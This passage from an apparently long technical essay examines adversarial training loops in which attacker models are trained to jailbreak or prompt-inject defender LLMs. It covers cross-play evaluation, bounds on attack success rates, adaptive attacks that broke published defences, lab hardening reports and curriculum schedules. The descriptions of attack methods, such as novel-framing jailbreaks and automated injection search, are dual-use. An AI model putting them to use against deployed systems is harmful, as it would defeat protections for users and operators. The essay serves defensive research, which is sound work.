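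A control experiment supports testing on several held-out attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained another defender in the same way, but on saved PAIR attacks. On BeaverTails, PAIR's score against it fell by 87%, while PAP's rose by 1%. The average score across all five attacks was lower against the CHASE defender (0.272 after one round) than against the PAIR-trained one (0.342), but a test on PAIR alone would have made the PAIR-trained defender look far better.

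After the first round of hardening, the defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation and reasoning, had dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe requests in XSTest, which are worded to look unsafe. It answered 8% of those that involved a game or a story. *CHASE* reports these side effects only for the first round. The defender refused more of the held-out attacks in each later round, but some of that improvement could come from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

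Three rounds are too few to show that the shrinking gains are, as Markasserithodi and colleagues put it, "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". A curve that levels off at 0.08 fits the three scores of 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 exactly. But 0.272 / n^0.75, where n is the round, fits almost as well, giving 0.272, 0.162 and 0.119, and it keeps falling towards zero. The score could also rise in a fourth round if the attacker found a new approach or the defender lost its resistance to an old one. The results come from a single sequence of training runs on one defender model, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the team started again.

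### What a steady success rate can hide

If the attack success rate (ASR) is 30% at the end of every round, both models may be improving at the same pace, neither may be improving, or each may keep returning to strategies it used before. Testing every saved attacker against every saved defender can distinguish these cases.

Call the attacker saved in round one A1 and the defender that trained against it D1, and so on. In the invented results below, each row is one attacker and each column one defender. The first loop is making progress:

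| ASR | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| A2 | 60% | 30% | 12% |
| A3 | 80% | 60% | 30% |

The second is cycling:

| ASR | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| A2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| A3 | 10% | 60% | 30% |

An alternating loop normally logs the ASR after the attacker trains and again after the defender trains. Those readings are the same in both tables, so someone who saw only the training charts couldn't tell the two loops apart. In both, A2 reaches 60% against D1, and hardening lowers that to 30% against D2. A3 then returns to 60%, and hardening lowers it to 30% again.

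The two tables differ in the matches that never occur during training. In the first table, the oldest attacker succeeds only 4% of the time against the newest defender, and the newest attacker succeeds 80% of the time against the oldest defender. Both sides also improve on average, with the attackers' success rates rising from 15% to 34% to 57% and the defenders' failure rates falling from 57% to 34% to 15%. In the second table, A1 beats D3 60% of the time, so the defender no longer guards against something it once resisted. Every attacker and every defender averages 33%, so three rounds of training have produced no overall gain for either side. If neither model were changing, every cell would be close to 30%.

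When an old attacker scores high against a new defender, that is stronger evidence of cycling than when a new attacker scores low against an old defender. The new attacker may score low because it has specialised, as some of Yin and colleagues' attackers did. An old attack that works again exposes a weakness in the current defender, whatever the cause.

The matrix also needs enough attempts per cell. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin is about nine points either way, so the matrix can distinguish 4% from 60% but not reliably 30% from 22%. All cells must use the same seeds, judge and number of attempts. If only the newest attacker and the newest defender are tested against all saved opponents, round n adds only 2n − 1 cells. Researchers have applied the same method to Go programs, and a later section covers the results.

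### When nothing succeeds

An ASR near zero is the hardest to interpret, because a robust defender and an attacker that has run out of effective attacks both produce it. The number of failed attempts can still be used to calculate an upper bound on the true success rate, p. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p the left side is close to −np, so the bound is about 3/n, which is 6% after 50 failures, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000.

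A bound of 1% is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Llama 2-7B gave no harmful answers when asked each of 50 harmful requests once, with no attack applied. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, at an ordinary sampling setting, their language-model judge marked at least one answer as harmful for 25 of the 50. A success rate of 0.7% per attempt, the same for every request, would be enough to produce that result. Some of the 25 may be judging errors, since a judge that scores every reply and wrongly marks 1% of them as harmful would report a success on 63% of requests after 100 tries.

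The bound also assumes independent attempts. Ten attempts on each of 50 requests give 500 attempts but sample only 50 requests. If a few kinds of request are easy to break and the rest are impossible, the bound on the share of easy requests is 3/50 rather than 3/500. If the judge catches only 80% of real successes, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.75/n.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported near-zero ASRs, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning with GRPO, a genetic search in which a language model proposed the changes, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, it rose from 2% on a fixed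 set of injections to 96% under the genetic search. Against two defences that rely on careful prompting, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled.

These results give reason to distrust a low ASR from any attacker that hasn't adapted to the finished defender, including the loop's own attacker if it stopped learning several rounds ago. They don't show that adversarial loops fail, because the trained defences in the study had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues say that only training which optimises the attacks inside the loop has given meaningful robustness in the past, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

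A more convincing test freezes the defender and trains a new attacker against it, starting from a model that hasn't been through the loop and using at least as much compute as the old attacker had. If the new attacker succeeds, the old one was exhausted. If it fails, the next step is to run the same training recipe against an earlier defender known to be breakable. Failure there would point to a problem with the recipe. Yin and colleagues' tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B showed that plain GRPO can be too weak a recipe. Running the loop's own attacker against earlier defenders also shows whether it has lost skills it once had.

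The attacker may also be too limited a model for the job. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, allowing up to 25 attempts at each. They removed the attackers' own safety training first, so that refusing to take part wouldn't count as weakness. For each pair they took the difference in ability to be

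δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where the scores come from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). Their median curve across targets is

logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79

When attacker and target have equal scores, this gives an ASR of about 31%. An attacker scoring 62% against a target scoring 82% would get about 7%. So in a loop that starts with a weak attacker, a low ASR may be due more to the attacker's weakness than to the hardening.

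The curve is a poor guide to trained attackers, though. Panfilov and colleagues prompted their attackers with known methods rather than training them, and they acknowledge that training could lift a weak model well above the curve. They also left four early Llama models out of some fits because those models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. The type of attack matters too. In their study, more capable targets were better at resisting requests for harmful content, but Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack with prompt injection. Training a stronger attacker and comparing the results is safer than relying on the curve.

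### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind's testing partly resembles a cross-play matrix, since its team continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Each attack searches for an injection that works across many invented conversations, and the team then tests the best one on conversations held back from the search. Shi and colleagues report both the ASR and the number of queries the search needed. The query count is useful when the ASR stays near 100%, because a defender that takes ten times as many queries to break has still become harder to attack. They found that adversarial training made Gemini more resistant with no noticeable loss of general ability, but they don't consider it sufficient on its own.

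OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a similar cycle for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, let it test draft injections in a simulator, and showed it the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all users. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The report gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much each cycle achieved.

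In July 2026, OpenAI reported testing its later attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios it had not trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Less than a year earlier, in a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, people had collectively succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a team can no longer assume that human testers are stronger than automated attackers.

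GPT-Red's success rate fell with successive OpenAI models, and only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. These results would form a single row of a cross-play matrix, with one attacker facing a series of defenders. They show that the defenders improved against GPT-Red. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so we would expect a low success rate. Wallace and colleagues report no result for an attacker trained against the finished model.

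Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include results from external benchmarks and adaptive attacks. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt and every scenario is equally vulnerable, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If the successes cluster in a few scenarios, most of the others may be safe.

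Reporting the ASR at several attempt limits helps separate those cases. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives an ASR of 0.1% for one attempt and near zero for 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the ASR for 100 attempts would have been almost 10%, so the few successes probably came from a small number of weak spots.

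Yin and colleagues' results on two other versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, show why that missing test matters. Attackers trained directly against those models had an ASR of zero on both, but attackers that had practised on easier targets broke them. The benchmark plants injections in the data an agent reads, so these results don't contradict the 0.05% for direct injections on Sol.

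## Starting the loop and scheduling the two sides' updates

Yin and colleagues' attackers could learn from GPT-5.6-Terra only after practising on easier models. A loop that trains both sides can have the same problem early on if the defender improves faster than the attacker. Before training starts, the operator has to choose how strong the attacker should be, when each side updates, and whether the two share weights.

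Four recent loops make these choices differently. AdvGRPO comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, AdvGame from Paulus and colleagues at Meta (ICML 2026), and MAGIC from Wen and colleagues. The fourth, *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), trains models that take images as well as text.

| Loop | Attacker at the start | Who updates when |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | Trained by GRPO against GPT-4.1 | Sides alternate every 10 steps |
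| AdvGame | No attack training | Both sides at every step |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuned on a pool of example attacks | Sides alternate every 15 steps, defender first |
| SecTOW | Trained briefly by GRPO against the original defender | Sides alternate by round, attacker first |

All four keep the attacker and defender as separate models.

### What a head start buys

In AdvGRPO, the attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters, first trains alone for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. This raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's ASR on AdvBench from 23% to 79% with a single message per request. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for this stage because they found that training against a fairly strong target produced attacks that also worked better on other models. The attacker then enters the loop against a weaker defender, Qwen2.5-7B.

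Simply removing an attacker's own safety training doesn't have this effect. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without its safety training was willing to attack, but its ASR in the same test was 22.5%, slightly below the ordinary version's.

If the attacker has no head start, the defender comes to dominate, but the problem may not start at the first step. When Wen and colleagues had an untrained Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 600 harmful requests, 37% of the rewrites drew a harmful answer from another copy of the same model. At that rate, if all requests were equally vulnerable, about 97% of groups of 8 rewrites would contain both successes and failures, which the attacker can learn from. An untrained attacker can therefore start with plenty to learn from and lose it as the defender improves.

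Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the head start and two other parts of their recipe by removing each one. Each variant ran for 300 steps with three random seeds. The first four columns give the defender's ASR on sets of harmful prompts, where lower is better. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks posted online. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the defender answered. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

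| Variant | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| No head start | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 | 3.1% ± 2.2 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |
| Sides switch every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 | 1.9% ± 0.5 | 96.3% ± 1.0 |
| Rewards added before normalisation | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 | 2.1% ± 1.4 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |

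(The full recipe normalises each reward term separately before adding them.)

Without the head start, the defender was weaker on all four sets. But three runs are very few for results this variable. The WildJailbreak averages differ by 10.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points. The comparison also favours the full recipe, because its attacker had 200 extra training steps.

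The spread may be more useful to an operator than the average. The published mean and standard deviation for the variant without a head start could come from two runs at about 22% and one at about 52%, or from runs at 15%, 32% and 49%. In the first case, the head start would mostly protect against an occasional bad run. The paper doesn't give the results for each seed, which would distinguish the two cases. Separate normalisation shows a similar pattern, with a smaller difference in the averages and a large one in the spread.

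Training against a larger attacker also seemed to make the defender more robust. The defender trained against the 7-billion-parameter attacker had an ASR of 8.1% on HarmBench and 31.7% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7% and 21.2% for the one trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker. On DAN the two were close, at 25.7% and 24.0%. These are single runs, and some of the second defender's extra robustness may come from refusing more requests in general. It answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which resemble jailbreaks, while the first answered 95.6%.

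### Practising on an easy target

Dai and colleagues initialize both the attacker and the defender from Qwen2-VL-7B and run the attacker's first GRPO steps against the original version of the defender. Attacks often succeed against this easier opponent, so the attacker gets a usable reward from the beginning.

The defender also gets a short period of supervised fine-tuning before the loop starts. This teaches it to refuse some requests, because a model that almost never refuses gives GRPO no refusals to reinforce. Dai and colleagues stop this stage early because training for longer made the model refuse 21% of the questions in MMMU, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark.

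In each of the three rounds that follow, the attacker trains against the current defender and then writes a large batch of attacks. The code tries each attack several times and keeps those that succeed at least half the time. The defender then trains on these attacks and an equal number of harmless requests.

| Defender | ASR on JailBreakV-28k | ASR on MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.2% | 67.3% |
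| Short supervised start only | 12.0% | 42.8% |
| After one round | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Same total training, no head starts | 9.3% | 42.0% |

Without the head starts, the whole loop did little better than the short supervised start alone. This effect is much larger than in AdvGRPO, and extra training can't explain it because Dai and colleagues matched the total number of training steps. But they removed both head starts at once, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the attacker's head start. They also report no repeat runs.

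The apparent contradiction between the two methods partly reflects how often the attacker succeeds at the start. An attacker that already succeeds 23% of the time against GPT-4.1 can learn from attacking it, but one that would rarely succeed against the current defender needs to start with something easier.

### Learning from a pool of examples

An attacker can also learn by imitation before any reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues needed this because an ordinary Llama model often refused to rewrite harmful requests. They took 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests from SorryBench, a benchmark that covers 20 styles of rewriting, such as role play, persuasion and translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning to connect each request with its rewrite. They added 20,000 harmless requests, which another model had reworded to look suspicious, and fine-tuned the attacker on the combined data.

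Their comparison complicates the case for a head start. All of these defenders began as Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Warmed-up attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
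| Untrained attacker, trained in the loop | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Warmed-up attacker, trained in the loop | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. The full method, in the last row, has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of any trained defender. The warm-up made the defender less robust to WildJailbreak, but it kept the defender useful in general and still answering harmless requests.

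MAGIC's results may differ from AdvGRPO's because the two loops treat harmless requests differently. In MAGIC, the attacker rewrites harmless requests to look harmful, and such rewrites made up more than two thirds of its warm-up examples. A better attacker therefore puts more pressure on the defender to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. In AdvGRPO, the defender receives harmless requests in their original wording, so a better attacker only makes the harmful half of the training harder. This would also explain why AdvGRPO's defender refused more disguised harmless requests after facing the larger attacker. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by adding harmless requests rewritten to look harmful to AdvGRPO's training.

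After training, MAGIC's attacker broke the original Qwen2.5-7B on 58% of the 600 requests, up from 37% for the untrained attacker. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded on 9.0%, while the untrained attacker succeeded on 10.5%. Those last two rates are too close to rank the attackers, so by the end of the loop, training gave the attacker no measurable advantage against that defender.

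### How a head start can narrow the attacker

Like Perez and colleagues' attacker, the one in AdvGRPO came to rely mostly on one approach, in its case presenting almost every harmful request as material for a novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied this collapse with the 14-billion-parameter attacker and GPT-4.1, the same pairing they use for the head start. An attacker given that head start is therefore likely to use a narrower range of attacks even before the loop begins.

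They tried two remedies that act on entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacker spreads probability over possible next tokens. The first was a bonus modelled on PISmith's exploration bonus, applied to the first five tokens of each attack, where the attacker settles on its approach. It kept entropy up at a maximum weight of 0.1, but at 0.15 it overwhelmed the rest of the training signal and the attacks became incoherent. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, rescales the updates so that entropy neither rises nor falls overall.

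| | No remedy | Entropy bonus (0.1) | Entropy-flow optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Final entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average distance between attacks on one request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered ASR by ten points and mostly changed the setting of the story. PISmith's bonus had helped far more, but its attacker had almost no successes, whereas AdvGRPO's attacker already had an approach that worked most of the time. Making the wording more random does not push such an attacker to try a different approach.

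Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for approaches that differ from earlier ones, varying its instructions, or adding jailbreaks from outside the loop. They tested none of these, but think the narrow range of attacks may explain why their defender did poorly on DAN. MAGIC's attacker started from 20 styles, and the defender reduced the ASR on DAN from 32.7% to 4.3%. The two loops used different judges and training requests, so this is only weak evidence that starting with varied attacks helps the defender.

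Narrowing also affects how long to train. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, since they expect further training to fit the defender to the attacker's habits. Dai and colleagues instead stop training when the variety of the attacker's queries falls 10% below its initial value, or when the defender refuses 5% of harmless validation requests. Without the variety limit, the final ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 37.4% instead of 3.0%, almost as high as without the head starts. However, their variety score compares wording, so it could miss an attacker that tells the same story in new words.

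### Updating both sides at once

Paulus and colleagues update the attacker and defender together at every step of AdvGame, rather than in turns. The attacker writes two versions of a seed, and a judge discards any that have lost the seed's meaning. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version. The judge picks the better reply to each version, then compares those winning replies to pick the better attack. Both models update from these choices. Because attacks are compared using only the better replies, the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender, which gave slightly better results.

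The models learn by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only a winner w and a loser l:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/q(w)) − log(p(l)/q(l))])

Here p is the probability the model gives to a text, q is the probability the reference model gives to it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser, both measured against the reference. The coefficient β, set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the reference.

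Pairwise judging has an advantage when the attacker is struggling, because a judge that sees the replies to two failed attacks can still prefer one, while a success-or-failure reward treats them alike. When the replies are equally good refusals, though, the judge's preference is nearly random, and DPO still trains on it.

Paulus and colleagues deliberately avoid a zero-sum reward, under which the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor safe. They instead give each side a specific kind of response to aim for, so gibberish serves neither. On a harmful seed, the defender should steer the user towards safe related information, while the attacker tries to make it comply. On a harmless seed, the defender should comply, while the attacker tries to make it deflect.

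The models that write attacks and replies are moving averages of the ones in training. After each step the code updates the average:

new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × current weights

This smooths out sudden changes, so each side faces a steadier opponent while both are learning. The paper sets γ to 0.95 and calls it a decay rate, which would normally mean that the average keeps 95% of its old value. In the printed formula, however, 0.95 is the weight on the newest model, so there would be hardly any averaging. Anyone copying the method should check how the code uses γ.

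Paulus and colleagues then changed one part at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B for both roles:

| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | DAN ASR | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each reply alone | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

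Arena-Hard tests general usefulness, and higher scores are better. The "fixed" attacker learned only to follow the output format. Training it beyond that helped, but less than either of the other two choices, and made almost no difference on HarmBench. Much of the loop's benefit may come from a good judge and steady updates, with a co-evolving attacker adding a smaller amount. The table has no repeat runs, and AdvGRPO's results vary across seeds, so the smaller gaps may not be reliable.

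AdvGame uses the moving average to generate training samples and returns the averaged models at the end, so the version without it probably lost the benefits of both.

The pointwise judge, which scores each reply alone, gave both sides higher validation rewards during training, and a smaller judge also gave higher rewards. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the judge. An operator who chose a setup by comparing reward curves would have picked the worse one.

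### The disagreement over GRPO

Paulus and colleagues also built a GRPO version of AdvGame, and report that it had large swings in reward and produced a weaker defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, report that GRPO was stable in every variant they ran.

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Bullwinkel and colleagues call training stable because the defender remained helpful on harmless requests throughout, while Paulus and colleagues looked at the rewards. The reward curves in Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs also fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps, and the WildJailbreak results of two of their variants varied widely between seeds.

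The final defenders are also closer than the descriptions suggest. The AdvGRPO paper prints AdvGame's published scores beside its own, but the two teams got different scores for the same untrained Qwen model (18.8% and 31.6% on HarmBench, for example). It is fairer to compare how far each loop reduced the ASR from its own starting point:

| Loop | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
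| AdvGame with GRPO | −53% | −68% | −13% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | −57% | −63% | −35% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | −75% | −75% | −39% |
| AdvGame with DPO | −85% | −88% | −72% |

Even this comparison is rough, because AdvGame drew its training requests from WildJailbreak, which probably helped it on that test, while AdvGRPO took its harmful requests from AdvBench. Still, with attackers of the same size, the "unstable" GRPO loop did about as well as the stable one on two of the three tests.

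AdvGame's DPO version clearly outperforms its GRPO version, but GRPO itself may not be the reason. The main GRPO run used a pointwise judge and no moving average. Making just one of these changes to the DPO version raised its HarmBench ASR to 14.1% or 19.9%, depending on the change, compared with 14.9% for the GRPO version. Without those two advantages, DPO looks no better than GRPO on HarmBench.

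Adding the features to GRPO caused problems, however. A pairwise judge made the GRPO defender safer but noticeably less useful. Sampling from the moving average raised the defender's ASR on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%, and on DAN from 31.7% to 63.7%, well above the untrained model's 36.3%. GRPO works best on samples from the current model, whereas DPO can learn from text a slightly older model wrote.

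On Llama-3.1-8B, the GRPO version failed differently. Its ASR was below 2% on all three tests, but it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7. The DPO version kept its general ability but answered only 69.9% of those harmless requests, and its ASR on DAN was still 42.0%, so neither algorithm gave a good result on every model.

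AdvGRPO's ablation weakens the obvious explanations for its stability. Helpfulness stayed high without the head start, with the sides switching at every step, and without separate normalisation. But the team removed only one feature at a time, so any two of the three might be enough for stability. They did not vary the judge (GPT-4.1, where AdvGame used Qwen2.5-32B), the graded scoring rules, or the use of low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays frozen. The judge and scoring rules seem the most likely explanation, given how much AdvGame's results depended on judging. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better reward design or tuning might have made GRPO work.

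No clean test has yet compared alternating with simultaneous updates. The closest is AdvGRPO's variant that switches sides at every step. It did slightly worse than switching every ten steps on three of the four test sets, but all of those differences were within the noise.

### One set of weights or two

No experiment isolates the effect of weight sharing either. The closest comparison is between AdvGame's GRPO version and Self-RedTeam, which uses one model for both roles. The GRPO version had a much lower ASR on WildJailbreak with Qwen, but it also changed the reward from zero-sum to non-zero-sum and used a different learning algorithm.

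The practical arguments for separate models are stronger. The operator can pair a 14-billion-parameter attacker with a 7-billion-parameter defender, or freeze one side while testing the other. The two sides can also start from different models. Paulus and colleagues started their Llama attacker from a version without safety training because the ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks. With shared weights, the defender would have started from that version too.

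Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory, but separate low-rank adapters can provide much of the same saving. When both roles start from the same model, a loop could hold one frozen copy and switch between an attacker adapter and a defender adapter. The operator could then release the defender's adapter and keep the attacker's private.

### The choices in order

1. Use separate weights, or separate adapters if memory is short. The experiments don't prove that this makes a better defender, but it keeps the remaining choices open and keeps the attacker's training out of the released model.

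2. Test the untrained attacker before starting the loop. If it refuses the task, fine-tune it on examples. If it tries but almost never succeeds, let it practise on an earlier or weaker defender. If it already succeeds fairly often, a stronger target is likely to teach it attacks that transfer better.

3. Include many styles in any example pool, and read a sample of attacks before co-training begins. An attacker with a high ASR and one approach will teach the defender to resist that approach. Disguised harmless requests belong in the pool too, because a stronger attacker may otherwise push the defender towards refusing.

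4. Match the schedule to the learning algorithm. With GRPO, alternating every 10 to 15 steps on fresh samples is a reasonable default, though the exact interval seems to matter little. With DPO, simultaneous updates work well if the samples come from a moving average and the judge compares replies in pairs.

5. Keep a control run with a frozen attacker. It costs less than a full loop, and in AdvGame it came close to the full method on HarmBench. If the co-trained attacker doesn't produce a clearly better defender, the money may be better spent on the judge.

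6. Set stopping limits for attack variety and for refusals of harmless requests before training starts, and run at least three seeds. A single run of AdvGRPO without the head start could have landed almost anywhere between a good result and a poor one.

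## Adjusting difficulty as the target improves

Giving the attacker a head start helps only until the defender catches up. After that, the operator has to keep adjusting the difficulty so that neither side wins nearly every time. A rule that makes these adjustments during training is called an adaptive curriculum. The idea is older than language models, and the simplest experiments on it come from evolutionary computing.

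### Disengagement in a counting game

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and copies the better ones with small random changes. In the competitive version, there are two populations, and a candidate earns points by beating members of the other one. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all candidates within each population have the same score, and selection becomes random. The term "disengagement" originally referred to this problem, and GRPO groups become uninformative for the same reason.

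Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, reproduced the problem in Counting Ones, a game simple enough for them to measure each player's actual ability. Each of the two populations contained 25 strings of 100 bits, all starting at zero. Each string played five random opponents, and the string with more ones won. The algorithm used only the results of these contests. They called the populations hosts and parasites, with the parasites in the attacker's role. They gave the parasites an advantage by making a mutated bit turn into a one 75% of the time in a parasite and 50% of the time in a host.

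In a typical run that rewarded parasites for every win, the populations disengaged from about generation 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500. During these periods both sides got worse, drifting towards the strings that mutation alone would produce (75% ones for the parasites and 50% for the hosts), until a lucky mutation closed the gap.

The remedy was to reward parasites most for winning often but not always. Let x be a parasite's win rate divided by that of the best parasite in its generation. Its fitness is

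f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

This equals 1 − (1 − x/λ)², so fitness peaks at x = λ and falls on either side. Cartlidge and Bullock call λ the virulence.

| Win rate relative to the best (x) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At λ = 0.75, the best parasite gets the same fitness as one that wins half as often. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random seed and lowered λ from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250, the second collapse did not happen. When λ was 0.75 from the start, both populations stayed engaged throughout and kept a high number of ones.

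Too much moderation can also limit progress. As λ fell, the two sides tended to stay well matched but stop improving before reaching the best possible strings, and reaching the optimum took stronger selection. Larger populations and more opponents per player also made disengagement less likely, without any change to the reward.

A second game tested whether keeping a population varied would have the same effect as moderation. Resource sharing splits the point for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, so unusual winners earn more. It kept the strings varied, but the populations tended to settle into a stable mix of mediocre strategies. Moderation instead kept the scores varied, and selection depends on that variation. A novelty bonus in red teaming has a similar limitation, since very different attacks that all fail provide no information about how to succeed.

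### Setting the moderation automatically

The right λ depends on how lopsided the contest is, which changes as both sides improve. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, describe a 2011 method, autonomous virulence adaptation, that updates λ every generation:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + Δₜ

Δₜ = μΔₜ₋₁ + α(1 − μ)(τ − Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the population's average score, τ is the desired average, α is the learning rate, and μ carries over part of the previous change so that one odd generation has little effect. The recommended settings are τ = 0.56, α = 0.0125 and μ = 0.3. If a population's average score stays at 0.90, Δ settles at 0.0125 × (0.56 − 0.90), or about −0.004, and λ takes about 59 generations to fall from 1 to 0.75. A faster rule applies in the first few generations. A red-teaming loop with three or five rounds would need a much larger learning rate, or would have to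 adjust λ within each round.

Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge's own method, substitution of the fittest, needs no such settings. It measures the gap δ between the two populations' average scores. Whenever the gap widens, it makes n × δ^(1/δ) substitutions, rounded up, in each population of n. With 25 strings per population and a gap of 0.5, it makes seven substitutions in each. The seven worst strings replace the seven best in the leading population, and the seven best replace the seven worst in the trailing population. The method also lowers scores in the leading population and raises scores in the trailing population by δ. In a version of the counting game, it found good solutions about as well as earlier methods did and kept the populations engaged more reliably.

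Both methods have to act before disengagement is complete. If every parasite wins every contest, every x is 1 and the formula gives all parasites the same fitness. If δ reaches 1, substitution replaces the whole population with itself.

Moderated rewards raise two other problems with language models. The formula requires a win rate, so the training code would have to collect several replies to each attack. GRPO's normalisation would also exaggerate the small reduction in reward for attacks that always work. In a group of eight attacks where four always work and four work 75% of the time, the rewards at λ = 0.75 are 0.89 and 1, but the advantages are −1 and +1. The update would therefore discourage the attacker's most reliable attacks as strongly as it normally discourages failed ones.

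A larger problem is that moderation rewards the stronger side for losing some of the time, and after many rounds of training the stronger side is often the defender. Rewarding a defender for failing a quarter of the time would let the attacker keep succeeding, but developers would not want to release that defender. Methods for language models therefore leave the defender's goal unchanged and change what the attacker faces.

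### Hardening the defender to move the attacker on

An attacker can also have too easy a time. If one kind of request keeps working, the attacker has little reason to look for another. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, deal with this by periodically removing the attacker's easy wins:

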